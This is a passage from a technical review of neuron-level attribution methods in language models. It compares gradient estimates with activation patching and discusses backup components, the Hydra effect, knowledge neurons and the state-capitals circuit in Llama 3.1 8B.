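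| Activation patching, denoising | 0.28 |

Integrated gradients found better circuits than activation patching by this standard, even though patching measures each component's separate effect exactly. Denoising did little better than a random ranking. Noising can miss components that have backups, and denoising can miss components that depend on one another, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuits.

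Integrated gradients seems to need no more than ten steps on this benchmark. When the inputs moved from one prompt to the other, five steps gave an average of 0.82, ten gave 1.30 and thirty gave 1.29. Conductance, which multiplies each gradient by the change in activation at that step, scored 0.83, almost the same as the simpler five-step version, so the theoretical objection to the simpler formula seems to matter little here.

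The low score for a single gradient is harder to interpret because Arora and colleagues describe gradient times activation difference as the same method as attribution patching, but their table has a separate row for AtP, which scored between 0.77 and 0.95 on ten of the 12 combinations. The difference may be because the definition of AtP takes absolute values, so it also gives high ranks to components that oppose the right answer. Whatever the reason, the difference is too large to treat 0.46 as the definitive score for attribution patching.

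AtP and AtP* each averaged 0.87 on the eight combinations with scores for both. AtP*'s corrections, which helped Kramár and colleagues find nodes with large patch effects, made almost no difference to the circuits.

Arora and colleagues traced much of the disagreement between methods to MLP blocks. The weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads much as MAttr did but ranked MLP blocks differently.

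### Scores for neurons

Single gradients did better when Arora and colleagues scored the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, treating each neuron at each token position as a separate node. They used four subject-verb agreement tasks and four arithmetic tasks, such as adding numbers or finding the month that comes a given number of months after another.

They also added a second measure, compactness, because CPR gives so little weight to small circuits. Compactness depends on how often the circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one, and it gives equal weight to each order of magnitude of circuit size. It rewards methods that preserve the correct answer with few neurons. Averaging over the eight tasks gives:

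| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| MAttr | 6.22 | 0.56 |
| Differentiable binary masking | 4.76 | 0.25 |
| Gradient × activation difference | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Differentiable binary masking also learns which neurons to keep, but it trains with a fixed preference for small circuits instead of varying the size. It came second on CPR and was worse than both gradient methods on compactness.

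A single gradient matched integrated gradients on CPR for neurons, although it had done much worse for heads and MLP blocks. This fits Nanda's argument that linear estimates work better for smaller activations, but the tasks changed along with the nodes, so the change in tasks could also explain the difference.

Compactness scores differ between tasks in a way that the average CPR doesn't show. On the agreement tasks, a single gradient averaged 0.62 and integrated gradients 0.68. On arithmetic, the scores were 0.34 and 0.52. A researcher who tested attribution patching only on subject-verb agreement would overestimate how well it finds small circuits for other behaviours.

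MAttr's CPR of 6.22 means that, averaged over sizes, its circuits favoured the right answer about six times as strongly as the full model did, measured from the fully corrupted run. Circuits that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. MAttr's circuits presumably score higher because they leave out neurons that push towards the wrong answer. Those neurons are part of how the model normally behaves, so a circuit without them is hard to regard as a faithful explanation, despite the higher score.

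MAttr's training objective explains much of this result. Arora and colleagues trained MAttr to increase the logit difference, while the gradient methods only estimate how each neuron affects it. Without learning, MAttr scored 1.51 on CPR and 0.60 on compactness, about the same as integrated gradients. Learning therefore produced nearly all the gain on CPR and slightly reduced compactness. When they changed the training to choose small circuits more often, compactness rose to 0.62, just above integrated gradients, and CPR fell to 3.90.

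Gradients are therefore still competitive with a method that trains its scores directly for picking a short list of neurons. Training is better at finding the set of neurons that drives an output most strongly.

### Agreement can depend on the model

A gradient estimate that works on one model may fail on another with a similar purpose. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that control robots using camera images and a written instruction. To find which layers respond to the instruction, they corrupted it by replacing words with synonyms or more general terms, swapping directions such as "left" and "right", naming objects that weren't in the scene, or deleting the whole instruction.

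Their metric was the error in the model's predicted movements. They patched the attention output of a whole layer, taking clean values into the corrupted run, and compared the results with gradient estimates from the corrupted run:

| Model | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 (p = 0.490) | 0.097 (p = 0.448) |

For GR00T N1.7, attribution patching predicted both the relative sizes of the effects and their order very well. For π0.5, neither correlation was statistically significant, and a lack of data is probably not the reason. A correlation of 0.089 with a p-value of 0.490 implies about 60 comparisons. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about $-0.16$ to 0.33, far below the result for GR00T N1.7.

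Prompts with swapped directions caused some of the largest errors. In four layers of π0.5, the gradient estimates for these prompts were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while patching showed strong effects in the opposite direction. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that these layers may have a threshold or be saturated. Directional prompts were only part of the problem, since leaving them out raised the rank correlation to 0.251 (p = 0.067) but left the ordinary correlation almost unchanged at 0.097.

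It is less clear whether the errors grow with distance from the output. Wulff and Cangelosi report that the estimates for π0.5 were worst in the early layers. But for the prompts without swapped directions, they describe the estimates as reasonably good in the early layers and increasingly too small in the later ones.

The two models also differ in how they feed the instruction to the part that plans movements. GR00T N1.7 uses separate attention layers for the instruction, whereas π0.5 processes it in the same attention layers as the movements. This could affect how linear the response is, but the models differ in other ways too, so the study can't identify the cause.

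A researcher who patched only the layers with high estimates would have missed the four layers of π0.5 where swapped directions had a strong effect, so it is worth patching a few low-scoring components too. These results don't give an error rate for neurons, because they come from the attention output of a whole layer, which is a much larger activation than a single neuron's.

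## What can the size of a gradient establish about causation?

The gradient is an exact causal quantity, the rate at which the metric would change if we intervened on a neuron by a tiny amount. Researchers also treat it as a low-compute substitute for an experiment when they compare it with activation patching. Problems arise when they use it to support claims about more than the effect of a tiny intervention, such as that a neuron with a small gradient does nothing.

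### The case for a causal reading

In most sciences, a slope is weak evidence of causation. If patients who take more of a drug recover faster, the reason may be that healthier patients can tolerate higher doses. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that research on neural networks has almost the opposite difficulties. We know the causal model completely, down to each parameter, and we can read every variable and run as many interventions as we like. But we don't know what most of the variables mean, or whether neurons are the right variables to study.

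Backpropagation differentiates this known model instead of fitting a slope to data, so a hidden common cause can't bias the gradient. For example, the neuron described earlier is active on every Spanish city, so its activation predicts the answer "Spain", but its gradient is exactly zero because nothing later in the network uses it.

A nonzero gradient also guarantees something about real interventions. Let $c$ be the gradient, and suppose the slope changes by at most $K$ for each unit of activation. If we change the activation by $\epsilon$, the change in the metric, $\Delta m$, satisfies

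$$|\Delta m - c\,\epsilon| \le \tfrac{1}{2} K \epsilon^2$$

For example, if $c = 0.4$ and $K = 2$, raising the activation by 0.1 must raise the metric by between 0.03 and 0.05. Any increase smaller than $2c/K = 0.4$ must also raise the metric. We can therefore prove, without running an intervention, that the neuron affects the output. However, we can't determine $K$ from the gradient, so we don't know how far the guarantee extends.

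The argument applies only to ordinary gradients. RelP uses the gradient of a modified model, which can be nonzero where the original model's gradient is zero. For example, SiLU has zero slope at about $x = -1.28$, but RelP treats its gate as a constant, which gives a slope of 0.22 there.

Zhang and colleagues describe interventions as "definitive evidence" that a component drives the output, and gradients as a fast approximation for choosing where to intervene. This is fair if we want to know the patch effect, but a patch gives definitive evidence about only one replacement value on one prompt. The metric can rise and then fall between the clean and corrupted values, so a patch effect of zero doesn't prove that smaller changes have no effect.

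Most claims about neurons go beyond small changes on one prompt, and they need further evidence:

| Inference | Does it follow from the gradient? | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is nonzero, so some small change to the neuron would change the metric on this prompt | Yes | None |
| The gradient is large, so patching would have a large effect | No | The activation difference, then a patch |
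| The gradient is near zero, so the neuron is irrelevant | No | A patch, including one with possible backups disabled |
| The neuron affects this prompt, so it has the same role in general | No | Tests on many varied prompts |
| The neuron affects the output, so it is necessary or sufficient | No | Noising and denoising, alone and in groups |
| The neuron affects the answer "Spain", so it represents Spain | No | What activates it across varied text, and interventions that test the interpretation |

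### Large gradients

The size of a gradient depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3. We could multiply its activation by 10 on every input and divide its output weights by 10. In a gated MLP block, this requires changing only the up-projection and down-projection weights. The model would compute exactly the same function, but the neuron's activation would be 20 and its gradient 0.03, which would change a ranking by gradient alone.

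Multiplying the gradient by the difference in activation between the two prompts removes this problem, because the difference grows by the same factor as the gradient shrinks. The product is also near zero for neurons that could affect the output but have nearly the same activation on both prompts.

An exploratory experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, compared the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with the same prompt about San Francisco. The correct answers are Austin and Sacramento. Many neurons with large gradients barely changed between the prompts, and patching them did not transfer the answer from one prompt to the other. Other neurons changed a lot but had tiny gradients. The experiment gave no counts for either group, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

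Even with the activation difference included, the estimates were too large. In one test on layer 19, patching selected neurons shifted the logit difference towards Sacramento by 5.71, while the gradient-based estimate was 7.70.

In another test, patching the 100 highest-scoring neurons moved a logit difference by 11.06, while patching 100 random neurons moved it by 0.05. This confirms that the scores can identify influential neurons. It is weaker evidence that those neurons have a special role, because ranking many neurons by estimated effect should turn up some large effects even if the model has no tidy mechanism.

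*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) calls neurons causally important if they have both a large activation difference and a large gradient. For any particular neuron, this label is still a prediction to check by patching.

### Small gradients

A neuron with a small gradient may still have a large patch effect because of saturation or cancellation. Patching the neuron exposes these errors in the linear estimate. Redundancy is a harder problem because a neuron can matter even when both its gradient and its patch effect are zero.

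Consider three neurons, $p$, $b$ and $n$, that each have an activation of 1, and a metric that depends on only two of them:

$$M = p + b - pb$$

Either $p$ or $b$ is enough to keep $M$ at 1.

| Neurons set to zero | $M$ |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| $p$ | 1 |
| $b$ | 1 |
| $n$ | 1 |
| $p$ and $b$ | 0 |
| $p$ and $n$ | 1 |

The gradient for $p$ is $1 - b = 0$, and the gradient for $b$ is $1 - p = 0$. The gradient for $n$ is also zero, because $M$ doesn't depend on it. So all three neurons have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect. No score that uses only these quantities can distinguish $b$, which is a backup for $p$, from $n$, which is irrelevant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. To tell the neurons apart, we have to remove $p$ first.

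### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found that this kind of compensation is common in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. They measured the direct effect of each attention layer and MLP block on the logit of the most likely token. They then replaced that layer's output with its output on other prompts and let the change affect the rest of the model.

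McGrath et al. expected that replacing a layer's output would do at least as much damage as losing its direct effect, because the replacement could also disrupt later layers. In most layers it did less damage. When they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect.

Late MLP blocks also reduced the damage. They normally lower the logit of the most likely token, but they lowered it less when an attention layer stopped promoting that token. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer with a direct effect of 1.0 would have a total effect of about 0.3.

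Self-repair can arise without dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of the network. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout produced the backup heads in GPT-2 small, but self-repair also occurs in Chinchilla, which was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may sometimes break components by accident, which would favor networks that have backups.

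Whether a gradient includes self-repair depends on how soon the backup responds. Suppose

$$M = p + \text{ReLU}(0.9 - p)$$

with $p = 1$ on the clean input. The second term is a backup that stays idle until $p$ falls below 0.9. Setting $p$ to zero lowers $M$ from 1 to 0.9, a change of $-0.1$. The gradient at $p = 1$ is 1, so the estimate is $-1$, ten times too large. If the backup responded as soon as $p$ changed, the gradient would include its response and could be close to zero.

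The estimate of $-1$ mispredicts the patch's effect but matches what $p$ contributes while the backup is idle. This makes it hard to say which component is responsible for an answer. McGrath and colleagues ask whether we should credit the layer that acts in the intact model or the ones that would compensate for its loss. Neither a gradient nor a patch effect can settle this question, because it depends on what we mean by responsibility.

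### Finding backups by removing the primary components

Gong and colleagues developed a method called conditional co-ablation to find components that become important only after others fail. The researcher first chooses a primary set $S$. For every other component $u$, the method measures the effect of ablating $u$ in the intact model and again after removing $S$. The score is the growth in that effect:

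$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\text{ablating } u \text{ with } S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(\text{ablating } u \text{ with } S \text{ intact})$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of the change in the model's output distribution. If we take $p$ as the primary set in the example above, $b$ gets a positive score and $n$ gets zero.

One experiment tested this on attention heads in GPT-2 small, using the Mary-and-John task. Three heads do much of the copying of the correct name to the output, and earlier research had identified eight backups for them. Ablating the three primary heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

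Gong and colleagues then measured how well different scores separate the eight backups from the other heads. They used ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Score | When measured | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating one head | Intact model | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | Intact model | 0.650 |
| AtP* with GradDrop | Intact model | 0.665 |
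| Conditional co-ablation | Before and after removing the primary heads | 0.941 |

Exact ablation in the intact model did slightly worse than the gradient methods, so better estimates of the patch effect would not have solved the problem. Comparing AtP* scores before and after removing the primary heads gave a ROC-AUC of 0.938, so the solution does not require giving up gradients. The improvement came mainly from measuring the heads in both conditions.

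Removing any important heads might make others look like backups, so the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage. Recovery of the known backups fell to about 0.40. Because rescaling is one source of self-repair, they also held the normalisation denominators at their original values. This raised the ROC-AUC to 0.983, so rescaling was not what made the backups stand out.

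#### The freezing test

Finding heads that become more important doesn't prove that their response preserves the behaviour. Gong and colleagues tested this by removing the primary heads and freezing eight other heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these eight kept making their usual contributions but could not compensate for the loss. Any further fall in the logit difference therefore measures how much their response would have compensated.

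Freezing the eight heads with the highest co-ablation scores lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight documented backups. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation. The high-scoring heads therefore account for much of the repair, including some heads that seem to be missing from the original list of backups.

The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. The scores had a positive rank correlation with the measured repair in 11 of 12 other tests, but the average across all 12 was only 0.12. The method also depends on choosing a sensible primary set. The experiments cover attention heads, so they don't show how often individual neurons act as hidden backups.

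### Redundancy among individual units

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) gives an example closer to the scale of neurons. Oskin trained a 125-million-parameter language model in which a quarter of each MLP block's parameters went to units that combine two values between 0 and 1. Each unit computes something like "A and B" or "A and not B", which makes a few of them easy to interpret. One unit in the first layer distinguishes common function words and punctuation from content words such as names.

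Ablating this unit's output changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, equivalent to changing a probability by about 0.1% of its value. Oskin then removed the direction associated with the same distinction from the layer's whole output. This raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same length. Oskin calls this "redundancy, not irrelevance", meaning that many units carry the feature, so the model doesn't depend on any one of them.

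The second intervention shows that the model uses the feature, but not how much this unit contributes, because removing the direction affects every unit that writes to it. A unit could track an important feature closely while contributing almost nothing itself. To measure the unit's own contribution, we could ablate it together with increasingly large groups of similar units. The custom architecture is another limitation, since ordinary MLP neurons may share features differently.

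### Gradients with respect to weights

Some studies that seem to test whether gradients measure causal importance use gradients with respect to weights. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small transformers, each with 16 attention heads and 4 MLP blocks, to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Ye ranked these 20 components twice, once by the size of the loss gradient for some of their weights and once by the accuracy lost when each was mean-ablated. The tests used longer lists than those in training.

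The average rank correlation was 0.72 for reversal but 0.27 for sorting, where it ranged from $-0.18$ to 0.64 across ten training runs. Ye calls components with low gradients but large ablation effects "Hidden Heroes", and those with high gradients but small ablation effects "Gradient Bloats". In the sorting models, Hidden Heroes were most common in the last layer and Gradient Bloats in the second.

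The name "bloat" is misleading for the sorting models. Ablating these components one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, but ablating them together lowered it by 43.8. The models needed these components as a group, which was evident from their high gradients but not from single ablations. Ye describes the joint effect as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure compares the joint loss with the average loss from one component. The sum of the separate losses would be a fairer prediction, and the joint loss exceeds it by less.

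These results bear only indirectly on neuron activations. The gradient for a neuron's output weights can be large just because the neuron is very active, even if changing its activation would barely affect the metric. Weight gradients also shrink as training succeeds. At a minimum of the training loss, the average gradient is zero for every weight, including weights the model needs. Ye used longer lists and averaged the sizes of gradients from separate batches, so the scores did not vanish, but they still measure sensitivity to changes in the weights.

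In *CascadeFormer*, Ahmad, Cao and Yun (2026) found a closer match between weight gradients and importance. They added up the size of each layer's gradients throughout training, then measured the damage from removing the layer. The rank correlation between the two was 0.62 in a 16-layer language model and 0.83 in an image classifier. It reached 0.99 in a language model with extra training losses attached to its early layers, though they caution that this design partly guarantees the result.

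They also tested whether large gradients *make* a layer important. When they rescaled the gradients during training to be the same size in every layer, the late layers became less important. In another model, they ran each of the last four layers several times with the same weights, which gave those layers more routes to the output. The late layers then became more important.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the structure of the routes matters more than the size of the gradient. The first experiment is good evidence against the idea that small gradients alone keep late layers from being useful. The second is harder to interpret, because a layer that runs several times does more of the computation, and removing it might do more damage for that reason. Both experiments concern how whole layers develop during training, so they don't establish whether a gradient in a trained model correctly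 estimates one neuron's effect.

### From one prompt to a general role

Ordinary gradients describe the model at one set of activations. On another prompt, different neurons are active and attention patterns differ, so the same neuron's gradient can change in size or sign. To claim that a neuron has a general role, we need consistent effects across varied prompts, including ones we did not use to select it.

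Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, tested this kind of consistency in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that solves school mathematics problems by writing out its reasoning before answering. Mishra ablated groups of MLP neurons, measured how much the loss on the reasoning text increased, and checked whether two separate halves of the problems produced the same ranking.

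| Neurons in each group | Rank correlation between the two halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

The rankings became reliable only for groups of about 100 neurons. A typical neuron changed the loss by 0.000024, while changes below about 0.0001 were indistinguishable from rounding error.

Mishra concludes that single-neuron attribution is ill-posed at this scale, whichever estimator we use. The experiment doesn't support a claim this broad, because it doesn't compare the stability of gradient rankings and ablation rankings. An ablation effect is the difference between two nearly equal losses, so rounding error can be larger than the effect itself. Backpropagation computes the slope without that subtraction. It has its own rounding errors, but gradient rankings could still be more stable than ablation rankings.

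Small effects are also likely because the metric averages the loss over long passages of reasoning, which dilutes the effect of a neuron that matters for only a few words. By contrast, the circuits of about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement worked on held-out prompts that tested one specific choice.

Mishra also ablated neurons in groups of 100 and compared each group's effect with the sum of its neurons' separate effects. The two had opposite signs in 90% of the groups. Mishra attributes this to interactions in which the neurons' effects cancel. Measurement error could also explain it. If each separate effect is too small to measure, a slight bias in the same direction would add up over 100 neurons. Either way, adding such effects together is not a reliable way to predict the effect of ablating a group.

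### Necessity and sufficiency

A neuron can affect the metric without being necessary for the behaviour. If patching it lowers the logit difference from 5.0 to 4.2, the model still gives "Spain" the higher logit. Whether the neuron is necessary or sufficient also depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

Noising tests necessity and denoising tests sufficiency, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuits. We can measure the difference with the two metrics used earlier for integrated gradients. Neurons $p$ and $q$ are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input. Here the noising effect is how much the metric falls when we corrupt $p$ in the clean run, and the denoising effect is how much it rises when we restore $p$ in the corrupted run.

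| Metric | Noising effect of $p$ | Denoising effect of $p$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $pq$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $\min(p+q,\,1)$ | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A gradient on the clean run gives the correct noising effect in both cases, and a gradient on the corrupted run gives the correct denoising effect. But if we compute only one gradient, we can't tell whether the neuron is unimportant or its influence depends on $q$.

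*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interaction effect" for the difference between noising and denoising, which measures how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the model. A positive interaction means the rest of the model amplifies the component's effect in the clean run, and a negative one means the rest of the model makes the component less necessary in that run. The backup heads in GPT-2 small have negative interactions, which is why noising gives them low scores.

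Denoising alone would miss other components. Some heads in the same circuit detect that a name has appeared twice, and their denoising effects are close to zero because those effects depend on other heads being in their clean state too. Patching in both directions would reveal both kinds of dependence, but it would still miss some interactions within a group that appear only when we patch several components together.

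In the same model, ablating all 144 attention heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than ablating only the 26 heads in the circuit did. Some of the other heads must therefore lower the logit difference when the circuit is ablated. Accurate estimates of each head's individual effect would not reveal this.

### What a neuron represents

A gradient measures how a neuron affects the metric, but not what information its activation carries. Suppose raising a neuron's activation increases the logit of "Spain" relative to "China". The same gradient could come from a neuron that responds to Spain, to Europe in general, or to any text that calls for a country name. It could also come from a neuron that responds to something unrelated and happens to have this effect in this context.

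McGrath and colleagues studied late MLP blocks that push down whichever token the model currently predicts. A neuron in such a block could lower "Spain" on the Barcelona prompt and "China" on the Beijing prompt for the same reason. Calling it an anti-Spain neuron would seem plausible from the Barcelona prompt alone, but it would be wrong. The neuron's activation would depend on the model's current prediction, and it might have no simple meaning in terms of the input text.

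To support an interpretation, we would need to look at what activates the neuron across varied text and make a prediction that could fail. If the neuron represents Spain, it should respond to Spanish cities in other kinds of sentences, and changing it should affect answers about Spain's language as well as its name. We would also need to check that it doesn't respond equally strongly to unrelated things. Even then, many neurons might represent Spain together, with none doing so alone.

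### Metrics, contrasts and artificial states

Replacing a gradient estimate with an exact patch does not correct a poorly chosen metric. Mishra shows this with reasoning models, which usually state the answer in their reasoning before giving it as the final answer. The model then only has to copy the answer, so the loss on the final answer tokens is almost zero. Ablating a head that helped to find the answer may therefore have little effect on this loss.

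Mishra ranked attention heads by their effect on the final-answer tokens and, separately, on the reasoning. The two rankings agreed weakly, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.35 in four models. In the two models with 1.5 billion parameters, removing the lowest-ranked heads left accuracy 28 and 32 percentage points lower when the ranking was based on the final answer than when it was based on the reasoning. Results for the two larger models were inconclusive. Because the rankings came from ablation, a gradient method that estimated the ablation effects perfectly would have produced the same misleading final-answer ranking.

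The contrast between the prompts also matters. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used exact patching to compare the rankings of heads from noising and denoising. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15.

They explain this with a bound on the interaction effect:

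$$|\text{interaction}| \le \|\delta_M\| \; \|\delta_B\| \; H$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and $H$ is the greatest curvature of the metric over the relevant range. Closely matched prompts keep both changes small, so noising and denoising tend to agree. For subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word, the correlation was 0.996. The disadvantage is that closely matched prompts test a narrower question.

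Gradients have an advantage over patching because they measure the effect of a tiny change, which keeps the model very close to a state that a real prompt produced. A patch can create a combination of activations that never occurs naturally. Multiplying the gradient by the activation difference removes this advantage, because the product estimates what would happen in that same artificial state.

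There is also no single correct replacement value. In the Hydra experiments, McGrath and colleagues found that the effect of replacing a layer's output varied substantially with the prompt that supplied the replacement, so they averaged over 15 prompts. A gradient estimate based on one of those prompts could exactly match the effect of patching with that prompt and still be far from the average.

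## What have these methods found about particular neurons?

Researchers have used gradient scores to look for neurons responsible for single facts, steps in a chain of reasoning, and whole types of task. They often then change these neurons as a test, so we can check their claims against both the scores and the test results. The earliest of these studies looked for neurons that store a model's factual knowledge.

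### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues proposed in 2022 that certain neurons in BERT, which they called knowledge neurons, express particular facts. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025) describes the method and adapts it to a newer model.

Dai and colleagues gave BERT sentences with a missing word, such as "Paris is the capital of ___". They used integrated gradients to score each neuron's effect on the probability of the right answer, moving the neuron's activation from zero to its recorded value. They kept the neurons that scored above a threshold, then tested them by setting their activations to zero, which should make the right answer less likely, and by doubling their activations, which should make it more likely.

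Suppressing a single neuron only repeats what the score measures, which is the probability lost when we set the neuron to zero. Amplifying it is a more independent test because the score doesn't cover activations beyond the neuron's recorded value. But neither test shows that a neuron is specific to one fact, because a neuron that made BERT more confident about every answer would pass both.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the neurons selected for a field in Llama-2-7B affect questions from that field more than unrelated questions. They used multiple-choice questions on six school subjects and factual questions in six languages. For each question, they changed the selected neurons and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. They divided the average change for questions from the neurons' own field by the average change for questions from unrelated fields. A ratio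 of 1 means the neurons affected unrelated questions just as much.

| How they chose the neurons | Subjects, doubled | Subjects, zeroed | Languages, doubled | Languages, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.0 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Dai and colleagues' method, adapted | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |

On the school subjects, the adapted version of the original method found neurons with no specificity. This doesn't show that the original neurons in BERT also lacked specificity, because Chen and colleagues changed both the model and the type of question.

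The paper's own method starts from the same kind of score but lowers it for neurons that appear on the lists for many questions. It also removes any neuron that appears on more than 30% of the lists. This left an average of 13 neurons for each subject question and 15 for each language question.

The removed neurons help explain the ratios of 1.0. The output weights of one neuron in the last layer promote the token "B", along with tokens such as "Bill" and "Bureau", and those of another promote "C". If the right option is B, the first neuron can raise the probability of the right answer, so a high integrated gradients score would be correct even though the neuron has nothing to do with biology or chemistry.

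The large ratios for languages are hard to interpret, since a ratio can be high just because the effect on unrelated questions is close to zero. Chen and colleagues also tried to switch the model's answers from right to wrong and from wrong to right by changing the neurons. This worked on 13% to 25% of questions, depending on the dataset and the direction of the switch, so the selected neurons influence the answer but usually don't determine it.

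#### Does changing a fact show where the model stores it?

A standard objection to the claim that knowledge neurons store facts is that we can change a model's answer without changing the part of the model that stores the fact. Suppose a neuron in a late layer raises the logit of "Italy". If we increase its activation enough, the model will say that Paris is the capital of Italy, wherever it stores the link between Paris and France. Similarly, zeroing a neuron that carries information about Paris to later layers could make the model answer incorrectly, even if the model uses that neuron for every question about Paris.

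Evidence that a neuron stores the fact would have to be much more specific. Changing the neuron should affect the model's answers to reworded versions of the question and to other questions that depend on the same fact. It should not affect answers involving other facts about Paris or the capitals of other countries. Finding such a neuron still wouldn't rule out that the model also stores the fact elsewhere.

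Suppressing or amplifying a neuron tests whether it can control an answer. The claim that it can is weaker but still useful, and most claims in more recent work on neurons are of this kind.

### The state-capitals circuit

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model could first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, Austin. Researchers at Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder to find features for these steps. Arora and colleagues later looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions of this type.

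They scored neurons with RelP, using zero as the replacement value, so each score estimates how much the metric would fall if the neuron were inactive. The metric was the sum of the model's five highest logits. They kept neurons whose score was at least 0.5% of this sum, which gave 257 neurons for the Dallas question. From these, they selected 23 by hand because their descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups:

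| Group | Neurons | What the descriptions mention |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Capitals, in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | States and statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | All include the word "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | For one neuron, words ending in "un" |

They then tested each group by steering, which means multiplying its neurons' activations by a constant. A multiplier of 1 changes nothing, 0 is zero ablation, and a negative number reverses the sign of each activation. They chose one multiplier between −4 and 4 for each group. Steering every group except "State" changed the model's top answer in a way that matched the group's name. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model answered with the capital of a different state.

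By steering the neurons, Arora and colleagues showed that most of the groups can change *which* answer the model gives. The scores alone couldn't establish this, because they use a sum of five logits rather than a logit difference, and a neuron could score highly by raising all five equally.

The test is less informative about how much the model normally relies on each group. A multiplier of −4 flips the sign of the activations and quadruples their size, which might change the answer even if setting them to zero would not. Steering random groups of the same size just as strongly would help show how much of the effect depends on these particular neurons.

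The six neurons for "State" may still be relevant despite this result. Steering them may have changed the probabilities without changing the top answer, or other neurons may carry the same information. The question may also be easy to answer without the word "state", since Texas is the obvious region to associate with Dallas.

### Steering one neuron

Arora and colleagues also tested a single neuron, L23/N8079 (neuron 8079 in layer 23), on all 50 questions. It had the highest score in the "Say a capital" group, and its automatic description was the word "is" in text about state capitals. That description applies to the neuron's negative activations, which are possible in gated MLPs because each activation is a product with a factor that can have either sign.

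They multiplied the neuron's activation by values from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.25, and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. Steering this neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state in "a majority of examples", although they don't give the exact number. For the Dallas question, this would mean answering "Texas" instead of "Austin".

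Multiplying an activation by a number from 0 to 2 changes it by at most its original size, so this is a gentler test than multiplying a group's activations by −4.

A change in the model's answer from "Austin" to "Texas" is good evidence that the neuron helps the model give a capital rather than a state. The neuron may be closer to a signal that the answer should be a capital. It affected questions about many different states, so it couldn't supply the right capital for each of them by itself, and the change to "Texas" isn't evidence that it stores the capital of Texas.

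Arora and colleagues go further and treat the neuron as evidence that the model maps states to capitals internally. The result fits this explanation, because we would expect the model to answer "Texas" if it got from Dallas to Texas but not from Texas to Austin. But the model might instead link Dallas directly to both Texas and Austin, with this neuron helping to choose between them. To distinguish these explanations, we could replace the model's internal representation of Texas with that of another state and check whether the model answers with that state's capital.

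All 50 questions also have the same form, so we don't know from this experiment whether L23/N8079 does the same thing for national capitals, or when the question names the state directly.

Arora and colleagues asked a language model for the opposites of six words, such as "hot" and "big", in nine languages. They found neurons whose scores depended on the word, the property it describes (such as temperature) or the language of the question. But they found no neuron that represented "opposite" on every prompt, and none that controlled the output language by itself.

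### Uncertainty from hand selection and automatic descriptions

The match between the six groups and Anthropic's earlier findings is less surprising because Arora and colleagues knew which categories to expect and chose neurons partly by whether their descriptions were meaningful. Among 257 neurons, some might fit each category even if the rest of the circuit worked quite differently. The steering results support their choice of neurons but don't show what the other 234 do.

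They also removed 12 neurons by hand after finding them in the circuits for every dataset, at many token positions. This is reasonable if the aim is to find what is specific to a task, but such neurons can still have large effects, so the circuit only partly accounts for what the output depends on. Seven of the 12 appear in the results of another experiment, in which the model had to infer a user's gender from a message. On one group of prompts, their average scores ranged from about 3% to 10% of the metric.

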